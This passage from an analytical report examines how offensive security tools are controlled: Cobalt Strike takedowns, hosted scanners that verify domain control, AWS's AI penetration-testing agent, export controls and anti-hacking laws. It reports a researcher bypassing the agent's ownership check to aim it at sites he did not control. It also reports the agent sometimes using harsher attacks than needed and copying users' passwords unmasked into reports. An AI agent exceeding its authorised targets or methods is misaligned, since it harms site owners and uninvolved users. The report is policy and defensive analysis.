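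The police followed with Operation Morpheus in the week of 24 June 2024, after an investigation that began in 2021, and announced it on 3 July. The NCA led the operation and Europol coordinated the international work. Police and companies acted against 690 Cobalt Strike installations at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and had taken down 593 (86%) by the end of the week.

The week of takedowns took a lot of work, and the attackers could still set up new servers. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) concluded that police action against malicious servers often had only a temporary effect.

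### What fell by 80%

Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025), from March of that year, gives much better news. Over two years:

- The number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80%.
- The partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains.
- The partners were taking servers down faster, on average within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks across the world.

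The 80% figure comes from Fortra, which gives neither the underlying numbers nor its counting method. Fortra has an interest in showing that its product has become less useful to criminals. The figure may still be accurate, but it could easily mean less than it appears to.

ITPro reports that the figure refers to copies observed each day. A daily count depends on how long servers last as well as how many the attackers set up. For example, if criminals started 20 servers a day and each lasted 35 days, an observer would see about 700 on any given day. If faster takedowns cut the lifetime to 7 days, the observer would see 140, or 80% fewer, although the criminals were starting as many as before.

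Fortra doesn't say how long takedowns took in 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from this. Censys found that Cobalt Strike servers stayed online for a median of five days in April 2025, compared with 18.5 days for Viper, another tool for controlling compromised machines. Short lifetimes make attacks harder, but some attackers probably move their servers deliberately, and a few days may be enough for them.

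Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, counts how many it identifies in each half-year. Shorter server lifetimes should not reduce its totals, and might raise them if attackers replace the servers they lose. The table combines three of its reports, *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024), *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025) and *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026). Sliver and Havoc are open-source tools that do much the same job as Cobalt Strike.

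| Half-year | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 |

The number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 34% between late 2023 and late 2024, and it was rising again when Fortra published its 80% figure. The table starts several months after the court order, so it may miss an early drop. Even so, the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile unless much of Fortra's improvement came from faster takedowns.

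Operation Morpheus had little visible effect on these numbers. Most of the decline came before it, and Spamhaus identified 12% more Cobalt Strike servers in the following six months. Some of those may have been replacements for the 593 taken down.

Spamhaus's count eventually fell by 80%, but only in the first half of 2026. Spamhaus doesn't know whether takedowns, a change in attackers' tactics, or both caused the drop.

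### Whether attackers changed tools

Sliver now ranks first on Spamhaus's list and Cobalt Strike ranks fourth. In the first half of 2026, Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104, so switching could account for almost half of the loss. Over the whole period in the table, the combined total for the three tools fell by about a third, much less than 80%.

Enforcement against Cobalt Strike achieved less if attackers also moved to other kinds of malware. Spamhaus identified 15,226 control servers of all types in late 2023 and 14,952 in early 2026, almost no change. Enforcement may have made criminals' work harder, but it does not seem to have reduced their total number of servers.

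Displacement alone doesn't explain the timing, though. Both tools fell in early 2024, Cobalt Strike sharply, and both grew in early 2025, when Sliver more than doubled. Some attackers may simply have preferred Sliver, or added it to what they already used.

Other trackers disagree about how much changed:

- Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, down from more than 6,000 in 2024, although another passage puts the 2025 figure above 6,000 as well. Sliver's share of the attack tools it tracks rose from about 15% to 23%. Most of that rise came from the shrinking total, since the number of Sliver servers hardly changed.
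- Recorded Future saw only a slight decline in Cobalt Strike in 2025. Its share of servers running offensive tools dropped from about two thirds to a little over half, partly because the company had begun to track more tools.
- Adding up Spamhaus's half-years gives a 7% increase in Cobalt Strike servers from 2024 to 2025.

Server counts can also mislead. The number of Cobalt Strike servers appeared to surge in December 2025, but Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* found that the surge was apparently a couple of installations visible at hundreds of addresses. If Spamhaus counted those addresses, its total for late 2025 is too high and the fall in 2026 looks steeper than it was.

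The location of Cobalt Strike servers is another reason not to give Fortra and its partners all the credit for 2026. Fortra's Bob Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were generally under US jurisdiction, but Bridewell found only 19% of Cobalt Strike servers in the United States and 42% in China. Fortra sends takedown notices abroad too, but it depends on the hosting companies to act on them. In Spamhaus's figures for early 2026, new malicious servers of all kinds fell by 61% at Alibaba and 66% at Tencent, the two largest hosts of Cobalt Strike in Bridewell's data. Perhaps these companies became stricter, or perhaps attackers had given up Cobalt Strike for other reasons.

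### Enforcement after a leak

Buyer screening probably kept many criminals from getting Cobalt Strike directly. The demand for cracked copies suggests this, though some criminals may only have wanted to avoid paying or giving a name. But screening did not stop people who already had a copy, and the court action came about eight years after pirated copies became popular.

By then enforcement depended on researchers being able to recognise a Cobalt Strike server from the outside, on Fortra's copyright in the program, and on courts and many hosting companies being willing to act, all of which had little to do with vetting. Sliver's servers are recognisable too, but its open-source licence lets anyone copy it, so its developers couldn't bring the same complaint about unlicensed copies. That makes attackers who switch from Cobalt Strike to Sliver harder to pursue through the civil courts. Police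 can still take down a Sliver server, but they need evidence of what somebody used it for.

A downloadable attack agent could be even harder to act against. That includes Villager, which some researchers describe as Cobalt Strike's successor, if the copy runs on the attacker's own machine. An agent that only has to open somebody else's invoice in a browser needs no control server, and its requests may look like any other visitor's, so a company like Censys might have nothing to find.

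A hosted model is easier to control than Cobalt Strike because customers never receive a copy they could crack. A criminal can steal a customer's login, but the AI company can cancel that login itself. To stop a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, Fortra has to find the criminal's server and persuade someone else to shut it down.

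## Hosted scanners that require proof of control over the target

Unlike Cobalt Strike, some scanners run on the supplier's servers, and customers buy access. The customer enters a web address, and the servers send the test traffic to it. The supplier therefore knows each target before the scan starts and can refuse to scan it.

Hosting also puts the supplier at greater risk from customers who test websites without the owner's consent, because the owner will trace the test to the supplier's network first.

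A target's address doesn't show whether the customer is allowed to test it. Some hosted scanners therefore require the customer to prove control by changing something on the target that only its operators should be able to change.

### How the check works

Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* and F5's *Verify Application in Web App Scanning* describe much the same procedure for two commercial scanners:

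1. The customer enters the address, say example.com, and the service issues a token, a string of characters to place on the target.
2. The customer adds the token to the domain's DNS settings as a line of text, or puts it in a file on the website. Anyone can read it there, but only an administrator should be able to add it.
3. The customer asks the service to check. The service looks up the DNS record or fetches the file. F5 warns that a DNS change can take up to 48 hours to spread.
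4. If the token is there, the service marks the domain as verified and allows the scan.

A stranger can also enter example.com, but can't put the token there. The supplier therefore doesn't have to judge whether a customer's story is plausible, as Strategic Cyber had to with the supposed police detective.

A hosted scanner can use a DNS record to check that the customer controls the target, so it doesn't have to interpret the attack. "Try accessing another user's invoice" is a sensible test on the customer's own shop but probably a crime on somebody else's, and the wording is the same in both cases.

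The two companies differ in what they allow without proof:

| | Snyk | F5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted proof | A file on the website, a tag in a page's code, or one of two kinds of DNS record | A file on the website or a DNS record |
| Allowed before verification | Superficial "Lightning" scans of websites | No penetration tests |
| Help for customers who can't pass | Snyk's support staff | An F5 account manager or engineer |

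Lightning scans check a site's encryption, headers and cookies. A website sends most of this information to every visitor, so a stranger gains little from the scan. Snyk can therefore let people try the product without giving them an attack tool.

F5 requires proof of control over the whole domain even if the customer plans to test only one application on it. It then treats every other application under the domain as verified. This suits a central security team but is awkward for a department that runs one website and can't change the company's DNS.

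F5 also tells customers that they can delete the token after the check. Unless F5 repeats the check, it knows only who controlled the domain on the day of the first one. Domains change hands, and the person who passed the check may leave the company.

### AWS Security Agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies the same check to its AI penetration tester, AWS Security Agent. AWS announced a preview of the agent in December 2025 (AWS, 2025) and made its penetration testing part of a larger service, AWS Continuum, in June 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers need an AWS account, but they can also test applications on their own premises or in other companies' clouds. AWS charges $50 per "task-hour" after a free trial.

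The customer supplies the target's address and, where needed, logins, source code and design documents. The agent first uses the application normally to learn how it works, then plans and carries out attacks. AWS lists the invoice flaw, technically called insecure direct object reference, among the weaknesses the agent looks for. Most tests finish within 16 hours. The agent does the same kind of work as a plain-English attack agent, but isn't quite one, because customers choose types of flaw rather than having to describe an attack in a sentence.

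AWS's security blog gives an example of the agent combining three findings into one attack. A conventional scanner might rate the first as an isolated, medium-severity problem. It would miss the third, a feature that worked as designed, because it would never reach the administrators' pages. The agent learned from a planning document that the designers had relied on a login gateway to keep other people out. AWS chose the example to promote its product, but it fits what other researchers found about scanners and business rules.

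Issue *#321* of the security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that AWS's agent scored 80% on a newer version of CVE-Bench under fairly realistic conditions, compared with about 13% for the best GPT-4o agents on the original version. The agent scored 65% with an older model whose training data ended before the first version of the benchmark came out. The newsletter leaves open whether the newer model had memorised some of the answers or was simply better. Even an agent that scored 65% would be very useful to attackers.

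AWS runs penetration tests only against verified domains. Its *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* gives customers the usual choice of verifying with a DNS record or a file on the website. If the customer already manages the domain through the same AWS account, AWS can add the record with one click.

A customer who verifies example.com can also test billing.example.com and every other subdomain without further proof. This is mostly reasonable when the customer verifies through DNS, because whoever manages a domain's DNS usually decides where its subdomains point. A file on the main website is weaker evidence of control over subdomains, since another team or an outside company may run the billing site.

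A domain's owner doesn't always know where its subdomains lead. On the same blog, AWS warns about neglected DNS records that send visitors to machines someone else controls. Security researchers at Intruder took over five US Treasury subdomains for about $3 each (*Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each*). A test of a forgotten subdomain could therefore hit a stranger's machine even if the customer had honestly proved control of the domain.

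**Private networks.** An internal application may have no public website or DNS record to check. AWS instead confirms that the target's name resolves to an address in a range reserved for private networks. The name must match the verified one in full, so subdomains aren't covered automatically. AWS's *Enable penetration test* explains that an administrator must also connect the agent to the network. Because a private address by itself doesn't identify an owner, the main evidence of permission is that someone with the right to grant access to the network has done so.

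### Control is not the same as permission

Snyk says that verification proves the customer owns the domain and is authorised to test it, but the check is much narrower. The technical reference for AWS's version, *VerifyTargetDomain*, says only that it checks whether the customer has set up the token properly.

Website owners often rent their servers, and the hosting company may have its own rules about testing. 7ASecurity's *Cloud Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud let customers test their own resources without asking first if they follow the published rules. Other hosts may be stricter, and checking a DNS record doesn't show whether the customer has read the host's terms.

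Many websites depend on services that other companies run, such as Okta for logins or Stripe for payments. A tester may need to log in through Okta but has no right to attack it. AWS handles this with a second list, of domains that the agent may use but should not test. AWS blocks requests to addresses on neither list at the network level, so this block doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. But because the agent can reach Okta to log in, the block won't necessarily stop it from attacking Okta. To prevent that, AWS presumably relies on the agent to follow the rule against testing those domains, or on some further control.

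Beyond the verified domain, AWS relies on the customer's promise. Customers are responsible for having permission to test every system they may affect.

Proof of control doesn't keep an agent within its target either, and agents elsewhere have left their assigned scope. Customers can't review the plan before a test, because the agent plans as it explores, but they can watch the logs and stop it. AWS also watches for attempts to reach other targets, and if it detects abuse, it ends every test running in that account. Under its service terms, its automated abuse detection for AI may also apply to the agent.

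In 2026 the researcher Richard Fan showed that he could bypass AWS's ownership check and turn the agent on websites he did not control, according to IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026). AWS does not seem to have commented publicly. But tl;dr sec reported in March that Fan had found five flaws and discussed only four, because AWS had not yet fixed the fifth. This suggests that AWS had fixed the other four, especially as it asks researchers in its *Vulnerability Reporting* policy to keep a flaw private until the company has dealt with it.

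A flaw like this is serious, but AWS runs the agent itself, so one fix covers every customer. Advisers at IANS recommend that organisations reconfirm ownership before every target and every action, which would also catch domains that have changed owners.

Fan's other findings concern owners who did agree to a test. AWS tells the agent to choose attacks that do as little damage as possible, but Fan saw it occasionally use more aggressive methods than it needed. The agent also copied users' passwords into its report without hiding them, and those users hadn't been asked to consent to the test. AWS recommends testing a separate copy of the application before it goes live, which reduces both risks if the copy holds no real customer data.

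Fan concluded that website owners can do little to protect themselves from unauthorised AI testing and depend on the supplier's safeguards. That seems right, because the owner of a site that somebody else wants to attack has no part in the check between the supplier and its customer.

### Consultants and bug-bounty researchers

A consultant who has permission to test a website but doesn't control it can usually send the token to the client, who adds it to the site. This is better evidence of consent than a contract, because the scanner's supplier can check it directly. It may take a couple of days, and somebody at the client has to be willing to edit the DNS settings. AWS suggests that customers verify a subdomain where they have permission to add records, which lets the client approve one part of its site. F5 requires the client to approve the whole domain, which is more than a consultant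 needs to test a single application.

If that fails, all three suppliers offer help from their staff. AWS gives the most explicit instructions. A tester who can't pass the check can open a support case, describe the business purpose, and explain why they are authorised to test the target. AWS's guide doesn't specify a document, but the obvious choice is the written authorisation that consultants normally get from a client before they start.

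With manual approval, the supplier goes back to something like screening buyers instead of relying on a technical check. It has to judge a letter and a story that could both be made up. It can at least contact the website's owner, who will know whether they hired anybody. If it doesn't, manual approval becomes the easiest way for an attacker who can't place a token to get the scan approved.

Bug-bounty researchers are harder to accommodate. In a bug-bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for useful reports. Its published scope lists the sites they may test and often the methods they may use. The researchers therefore have permission, but a company with thousands of them is unlikely to add a token for each one.

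Bug bounty researchers could use a programme's published scope as evidence of permission. It is more reliable than a letter, since a reviewer can read it on the company's own website or on the platform that runs the programme. But the scope permits only certain kinds of testing, and many programmes restrict automated tools, so a supplier that accepted it as proof would have to apply those limits to the agent. A researcher who takes part in ten programmes might also have to open ten support cases. The verification guides from Snyk, F5 and AWS don't mention bug bounties.

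A company could instead add one standing record that allowed any researcher in its programme to use a particular supplier's agent. The supplier would still have to check who had joined the programme. Until somebody offers this, many bug-bounty researchers will probably keep using tools that run on their own computers and don't require a token.

Requiring proof of control also rules out large surveys of other people's sites. Dan Farmer could carry out his 1996 survey without asking the sites' owners because he ran SATAN himself. Snyk would allow only its superficial scan on unverified sites, and F5 and AWS would refuse to run penetration tests on them.

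### A check compared with a promise

Desktop scanners such as Nessus and ZAP rely on users to promise that they have permission to scan the target. A criminal can lie and scan anyway, and the supplier will probably never find out. The browser agent of Pasupuleti and colleagues doesn't require even this promise.

AWS also asks users for a promise, but combines it with a domain check. Its instructions for coding assistants that set up penetration tests tell the assistant to confirm before every test that the user is authorised (AWS, 2026). A user without authorisation can say yes, but the domain check should still stop them if they name a website they can't verify.

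Hosted scanners have the same weakness as the commercial version of Klaus's ISS, which could scan only certain networks. Attackers can instead use free tools without such limits. AWS's proof-of-control requirement does little to hinder a competent attacker if ZAP or AuthProbe can manage the attack, such as reading another user's invoice.

Proof of control matters more if the hosted agent can do something that the free tools can't. AWS already runs several advanced cyber models for customers of a related service, which finds and fixes flaws in code, so they don't have to arrange access to the models themselves. An AI company could release its strongest models to penetration testers in the same way, as an agent that works only on verified domains. Some AI companies check customers' identities, but that doesn't show whose website a customer wants to attack.

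## Export controls and laws against hacking tools

Governments restrict attack tools mainly through export controls, which limit who can receive a tool abroad, and through criminal laws against making, supplying or obtaining one for an attack. Lawmakers designed both for programs that people build, copy and hand over. These laws fit a hosted language model badly because its customers never receive a copy and most of them use it for something other than hacking.

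### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries, including Russia but not China, on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the agreement's lists have no legal force until a member country writes them into its own law, and each country decides how to do that. In 2013 the members added entries on "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

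To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protections such as sandboxing. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that the program carries out somebody else's instructions.

The entries control the systems that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. With a tool like Cobalt Strike, the component on the victim's machine would be the intrusion software, and the program the operator uses to direct it would be the kind of system the entries were meant to control. If the entries had also covered intrusion software, a company that found malware on its network might have needed a licence to send a sample to an analyst abroad.

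### The US proposal of 2015

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule to implement the entries. Rapid7 would have needed a licence to export its commercial versions of Metasploit to any country except Canada. Most existing exceptions would not have applied, so a US company would have needed a licence to send the software to its own office abroad, as would a tester travelling with it on a laptop. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States also counts as an export.

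BIS planned to refuse most applications for products with "zero-day" or "rootkit" capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine). Rapid7 feared that this policy might cover Metasploit, depending on how BIS used the terms. The open-source Metasploit Framework would have stayed exempt, so the burden would have fallen on paying customers.

BIS received almost 300 comments. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the main objections under three headings:

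- The entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items they were meant to control.
- Companies would need licences for a great many legitimate transactions that improve security.
- Controls on the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software could cripple research.

The objection about research was probably the most serious. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation may be the knowledge the rule controlled. The flaw would stay open while the researcher waited for a licence. There was some evidence that such rules could hinder research. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the Wassenaar rules made it legally difficult to move exploits.

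Many of the companies that objected sold the products in question, but the US government accepted that the problem was real. It renegotiated the entries with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its own proposal. The revised text of December 2017 describes the controlled tools in terms of "command and control", which is narrower than the original wording. It exempts technical knowledge exchanged to fix a vulnerability or respond to an incident. It also exempts products that only deliver basic software updates, because they too send code to other people's machines and change how those machines run.

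### The rule in force since March 2022

BIS published a new rule in October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS revised it that May in the Federal Register (2022). This time it received only 12 comments, which suggests the revision had met most of the earlier objections.

The rule requires a licence for controlled tools but adds a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The table simplifies the exception, which has further exemptions for a few countries.

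| Recipient | Can the exporter use the exception? |
| --- | --- |
| Private company or person in most countries | Yes |
| Private company or person in a country such as China or Russia | Only if the recipient is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary, or the export is for fixing a vulnerability or responding to an incident |
| Government body in any of a longer list of countries | Generally no |
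| Anyone in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea | No |
| Anyone the exporter knows will use the tool without the system owner's authorisation | No |

Most of this concerns foreign governments. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* gives the example of an American who trains a private company's security staff in one of the countries of concern. The trainer can share controlled software with the staff under the exception, but needs a licence if local officials will attend.

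Only the last row directly concerns unauthorised hacking. Exporters lose the exception if they know or have "reason to know" that the recipient will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if an exporter deliberately ignored the facts. But exporters don't have to get proof that a customer controls its targets. Several commenters asked BIS when an exporter would have reason to know, and it referred them to its general advice on knowing one's customers.

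Penetration-testing tools often encrypt their traffic, which puts them under older encryption controls with a separate exception. An exporter could have avoided the condition about authorisation by adding encryption to a tool. BIS closed this loophole in May 2022 by adding the same condition to the encryption exception, for network penetration tools and some automated tools that analyse vulnerabilities.

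The official answers also list what the intrusion-software entries leave out:

- software and technical knowledge that somebody has published
- exploits, including secret ones
- vulnerability scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them and extracting data
- penetration-testing tools that are not designed to avoid detection
- services, which include hacking itself unless it involves exporting a controlled tool

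Export controls don't cover ZAP or the Metasploit Framework because their code is published. They don't cover Nessus either, even though its scanning engine is proprietary, because it is a scanner. They do cover Metasploit Pro and Cobalt Strike, which is partly why Rapid7 and Fortra screen foreign buyers. The controls can keep supported commercial products from particular governments, but they can't keep exploits from criminals, because the Framework is free.

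### One agent, supplied in four ways

The entries probably don't cover an agent that only tries to open another user's invoice. It sends ordinary web requests, doesn't try to hide from monitoring tools, and delivers no code to the website. A general browser agent isn't specially designed for intrusion software either.

An agent built to write exploits that evade detection, deliver them and direct the compromised machines would come much closer. Suppose a US company has developed such an agent and that it meets the definition. Whether the company needs a licence then depends on how it supplies the agent:

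| How the company supplies the agent | Position under the 2022 rule |
| --- | --- |
| It publishes the code for anyone to download | Outside the rules |
| It sends a private copy to a customer abroad | An export, which needs a licence or an exception |
| Its own staff run the agent from a US server to test a client abroad | Not an export |
| A customer abroad logs in and runs the agent on the US server | Probably not an export, by the same reasoning |

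The third row comes directly from BIS, which told a professional tester that running testing software from a US server needs no licence. The fourth row is inferred from that answer, which concerned an American operating the software. A foreign customer typing the instructions is a different case, though the software stays on the server in both.

These rules are partly backwards as a way to prevent crime. They are strictest when a company sends a private copy of an agent to a customer it can identify, and they don't apply when the company publishes the agent. The exemption for published code protects research, and governments would struggle to stop such code from spreading anyway, but the exemption leaves the easiest source of attack tools unregulated.

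The exemption for hosting does less harm. If it encourages suppliers to host their tools, access will be easier to control, although BIS doesn't seem to have intended this.

An agent could also turn a hosted test into an export. According to BIS, running scripts on a client's machine abroad is not necessarily an export, but first downloading a controlled tool onto the client's network could require a licence. A human tester can decide in advance which tools not to take abroad. An agent that plans as it goes might copy a tool to a foreign machine during a test, and the company might find out only from the logs.

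### Remote access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government treated access to a hosted model as an export. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

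The government cited national security but did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. Its legal basis was open to question. A customer of a hosted model sends and receives text, while the model stays on the company's servers. By the reasoning BIS had applied to testing software, that would not be an export of the model. A better argument for the order is that some of a model's answers could transfer controlled knowledge, such as how to develop an exploit that evades detection. But that would justify restricting those answers, and would hardly justify requiring a licence for every foreigner who uses the model for ordinary tasks.

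The order lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted it on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could withdraw them from everyone almost at once, which Tenable could never have done with old copies of Nessus. But it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Such checks would make a similar order easier to carry out, but they would do little against ordinary crime, since they would admit American criminals and exclude legitimate foreign users such as a Dutch bank's security team. The order also named only two models, so an attacker could have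 switched to another company's model or an open-weight one.

A more lasting change came on 19 November 2026 with a new rule on chip exports, which BIS (2026) describes as a response to "remote access". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Someone running an attack agent on a single rented server would be far below it, and the rule doesn't restrict who may log in to an American company's model.

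The same rule removed the export entry for AI model weights. That entry dated from January 2025, and BIS had announced within months that it would not enforce it. With the entry gone, an attack agent comes under US export control mainly if it fits the older entries on intrusion software or encryption, or if the government sends its developer another letter.

### Three tests in criminal law

Criminal law also covers tools that never cross a border. The main international text is the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that more than 70 countries have joined. Under Article 6, member countries must make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute, obtain or possess a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. However, countries may opt out of much of the article.

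The drafters' explanatory report describes the wording as a compromise. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove almost any case if the article had covered only programs designed exclusively for crime, but covering every program a criminal could use would have caught legitimate products. Article 6 also rules out liability where the purpose is not criminal, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

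Britain went further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since October 2008, applies to any "article", including any program or electronic data, whatever its design. The section covers three kinds of conduct:

- making, adapting or supplying an article and intending it for use in a computer offence
- supplying an article and believing that somebody is likely to use it in one
- obtaining an article in order to commit an offence or to supply it for one

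The maximum sentence is two years. The section has no explicit exemption for authorised testing, though a tester with permission isn't committing the underlying offence.

The part about belief worried security professionals most, because the Act doesn't define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service has partly filled that gap with guidance directing prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the article solely for crime, whether companies sell it through legitimate channels, and whether it has many legitimate users. Prosecutors also consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, for example whether the supplier posted it openly or sent it only to vetted professionals. Screening buyers, as Fortra does, should therefore help a supplier in court, even if some copies end up with criminals.

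Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, which dates from August 2007, punishes anyone who makes, obtains or distributes a program "whose purpose" is to illegally spy on or intercept data, if they do so to prepare such an offence. Critics objected that a program has many uses and no purpose of its own. The head of a security company, a university teacher and a computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the section made their work or software illegal.

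The court rejected all three complaints in May 2009 because it saw no real risk of prosecution. It held that a program falls under the section only if its developer intended it for crime, or if somebody altered it with that intention. The intention must also show in the program itself or in marketing plainly aimed at illegal use. A program isn't covered merely because it could be used in an attack. Someone who obtains real malware for an authorised test isn't guilty, because they aren't preparing an offence.

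| | Budapest, Article 6 | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design of the tool | Primarily for an offence | Irrelevant to the definition | Visibly intended for an offence |
| State of mind | Intends criminal use | Intends criminal use or, for a supplier, believes it likely | Intends to prepare an offence |
| Authorised testing | Expressly exempt | Not mentioned | Exempt under the court's 2009 reading |

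### Prosecutions and deterred research

The best-known British convictions are of people who sold tools or services to criminals. Adam Mudd ran Titanium Stresser, a website whose paying customers used it to knock other sites offline more than 1.7 million times. Goncalo Esteves sold software for disguising malware and ran a service that let customers check whether antivirus products could still detect their malware. Both men would have struggled to argue that their customers were testing their own systems. Both pleaded guilty, including to offences under section 3A, and received two-year sentences, Mudd in 2017 and Esteves in 2018.

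In an American case involving a tool with more legitimate uses, Taylor Huddleston sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. He at first defended it as a product for honest administrators, but he had advertised it on a hacking forum, and its features included stealing passwords. He pleaded guilty to helping his customers break into computers and was sentenced in 2018 to 33 months in prison. US prosecutors relied on the general law against aiding a crime, which required them to show what he intended. A German prosecutor would similarly have looked at how he marketed the program.

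Prosecutors seem to have shown little interest in the makers of ordinary scanners. In 2007 a German computer magazine tested section 202c by reporting the government's information-security office to prosecutors because its website linked to a password cracker, and they declined to take the case.

The German law deterred some researchers before the Constitutional Court narrowed it. The developer of KisMAC, a tool for finding and testing wireless networks, stopped work on it in 2007 because of the law, and the researcher Stefan Esser took his PHP exploits offline. These are individual cases, and copies of the software remained available abroad. The cases suggest that unclear wording can deter law-abiding developers even if nobody is convicted, while criminals have less reason to care about an additional offence.

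British evidence comes mostly from surveys. In one published in 2020 by the trade body techUK and the CyberUp Campaign, which wants the Computer Misuse Act reformed, 80% of security professionals said they worried about breaking the law in their work. The campaign stood to benefit from a high figure. The survey also covered the whole Act, and much of the worry is about accessing other people's systems without permission, which is a separate offence from supplying a tool.

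### A browser agent that nobody designed for attacks

A general browser agent would easily pass the Budapest test. Its developer designed it for shopping, forms and other office work, so it isn't "primarily" for crime, and doesn't intend anyone to attack a website with it. The outcome could change for someone who adapts the agent by adding attack instructions and tools for avoiding detection, and wants people to use it illegally.

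The German test leads to much the same answer. An agent's ability to open a stranger's invoice shows only that it is suitable for an offence. A seller who advertised the same agent as a way into other people's accounts would risk prosecution, because the marketing would reveal the intention. It's less clear that opening the invoice would be data espionage, because German law requires the attacker to overcome a protection against access, and a site with broken access control may never have checked whose invoice it was.

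The British test is harder to apply. Suppose an AI company has 10 million customers and one in 10,000 uses the agent for break-ins. The company can be practically certain that about a thousand customers will commit offences, yet the chance that any particular customer will is 0.01%. The company is at risk if "likely" in the test refers to the product as a whole, but safe if it refers to each customer. The Crown Prosecution Service's emphasis on widespread legitimate use makes a prosecution improbable on either reading.

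But if the company's monitoring shows that a customer is working through strangers' accounts on a shop's website, and the company keeps serving that customer, a prosecutor could argue that it now believes further offences are likely. The developer of an open-weight model would rarely be in that position, because it can't see what people do with their copies. The British test therefore puts more pressure on suppliers with more control, which is sensible, but it also gives companies a reason not to monitor their customers too closely.

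Hosting a tool protects its provider less from section 3A than from export controls. Mudd's customers used his program through his website and did not need their own copy, yet he pleaded guilty to a supply offence. Because of his plea, the court did not have to decide whether hosted access always counts as supplying an article.

The British section could even apply to the instruction, because a written attack prompt is electronic data. Somebody who sells a collection of prompts for stealing customer records, intending buyers to use them, may be supplying an article. Section 202c fits less well, because a plain-English sentence isn't obviously a computer program. Courts don't seem to have ruled on this yet.

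All three laws are much easier to apply to the user. Someone who signs up for an agent in order to read strangers' invoices probably commits an offence under section 3A before sending the first request, and the AI company may have a record of exactly what they asked for. If they run an open-weight model on their own computer instead, the only record is on that computer, which the police would first have to find.

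## Villager, HexStrike AI and Strix: freely downloadable attack agents

Villager, HexStrike AI and Strix are three of the best-known working attack agents that anyone can download without giving a name or a reason. Users run them on their own computers, so the developers have little control over what users do with them. But none of the three includes a language model. Each relies on a separate model to make its decisions, and the company that runs that model may still be able to refuse its requests.

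### Three free agents

Cyberspike, a group apparently based in China, published Villager on 23 July 2025 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) gave the first detailed account of it. The operator types an objective, such as finding and exploiting a particular website's weaknesses. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek splits the objective into smaller tasks, and Villager carries them out with a browser, its own code or the conventional tools in Kali Linux. If a task fails, the model makes a new plan.

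In 2023 Cyberspike sold a different program, for controlling other people's computers. Regalado and Rousseau found that its components were the same files as AsyncRAT, a free program popular with criminals. The 2023 program required a login, which it checked against a server in China. Villager is free to install, but it fetches its Kali tools from Cyberspike's own server, so Cyberspike could presumably cut off access to them. Villager also deletes those tools and their activity logs after 24 hours, which is odd for authorised testers, who normally have to document what they did.

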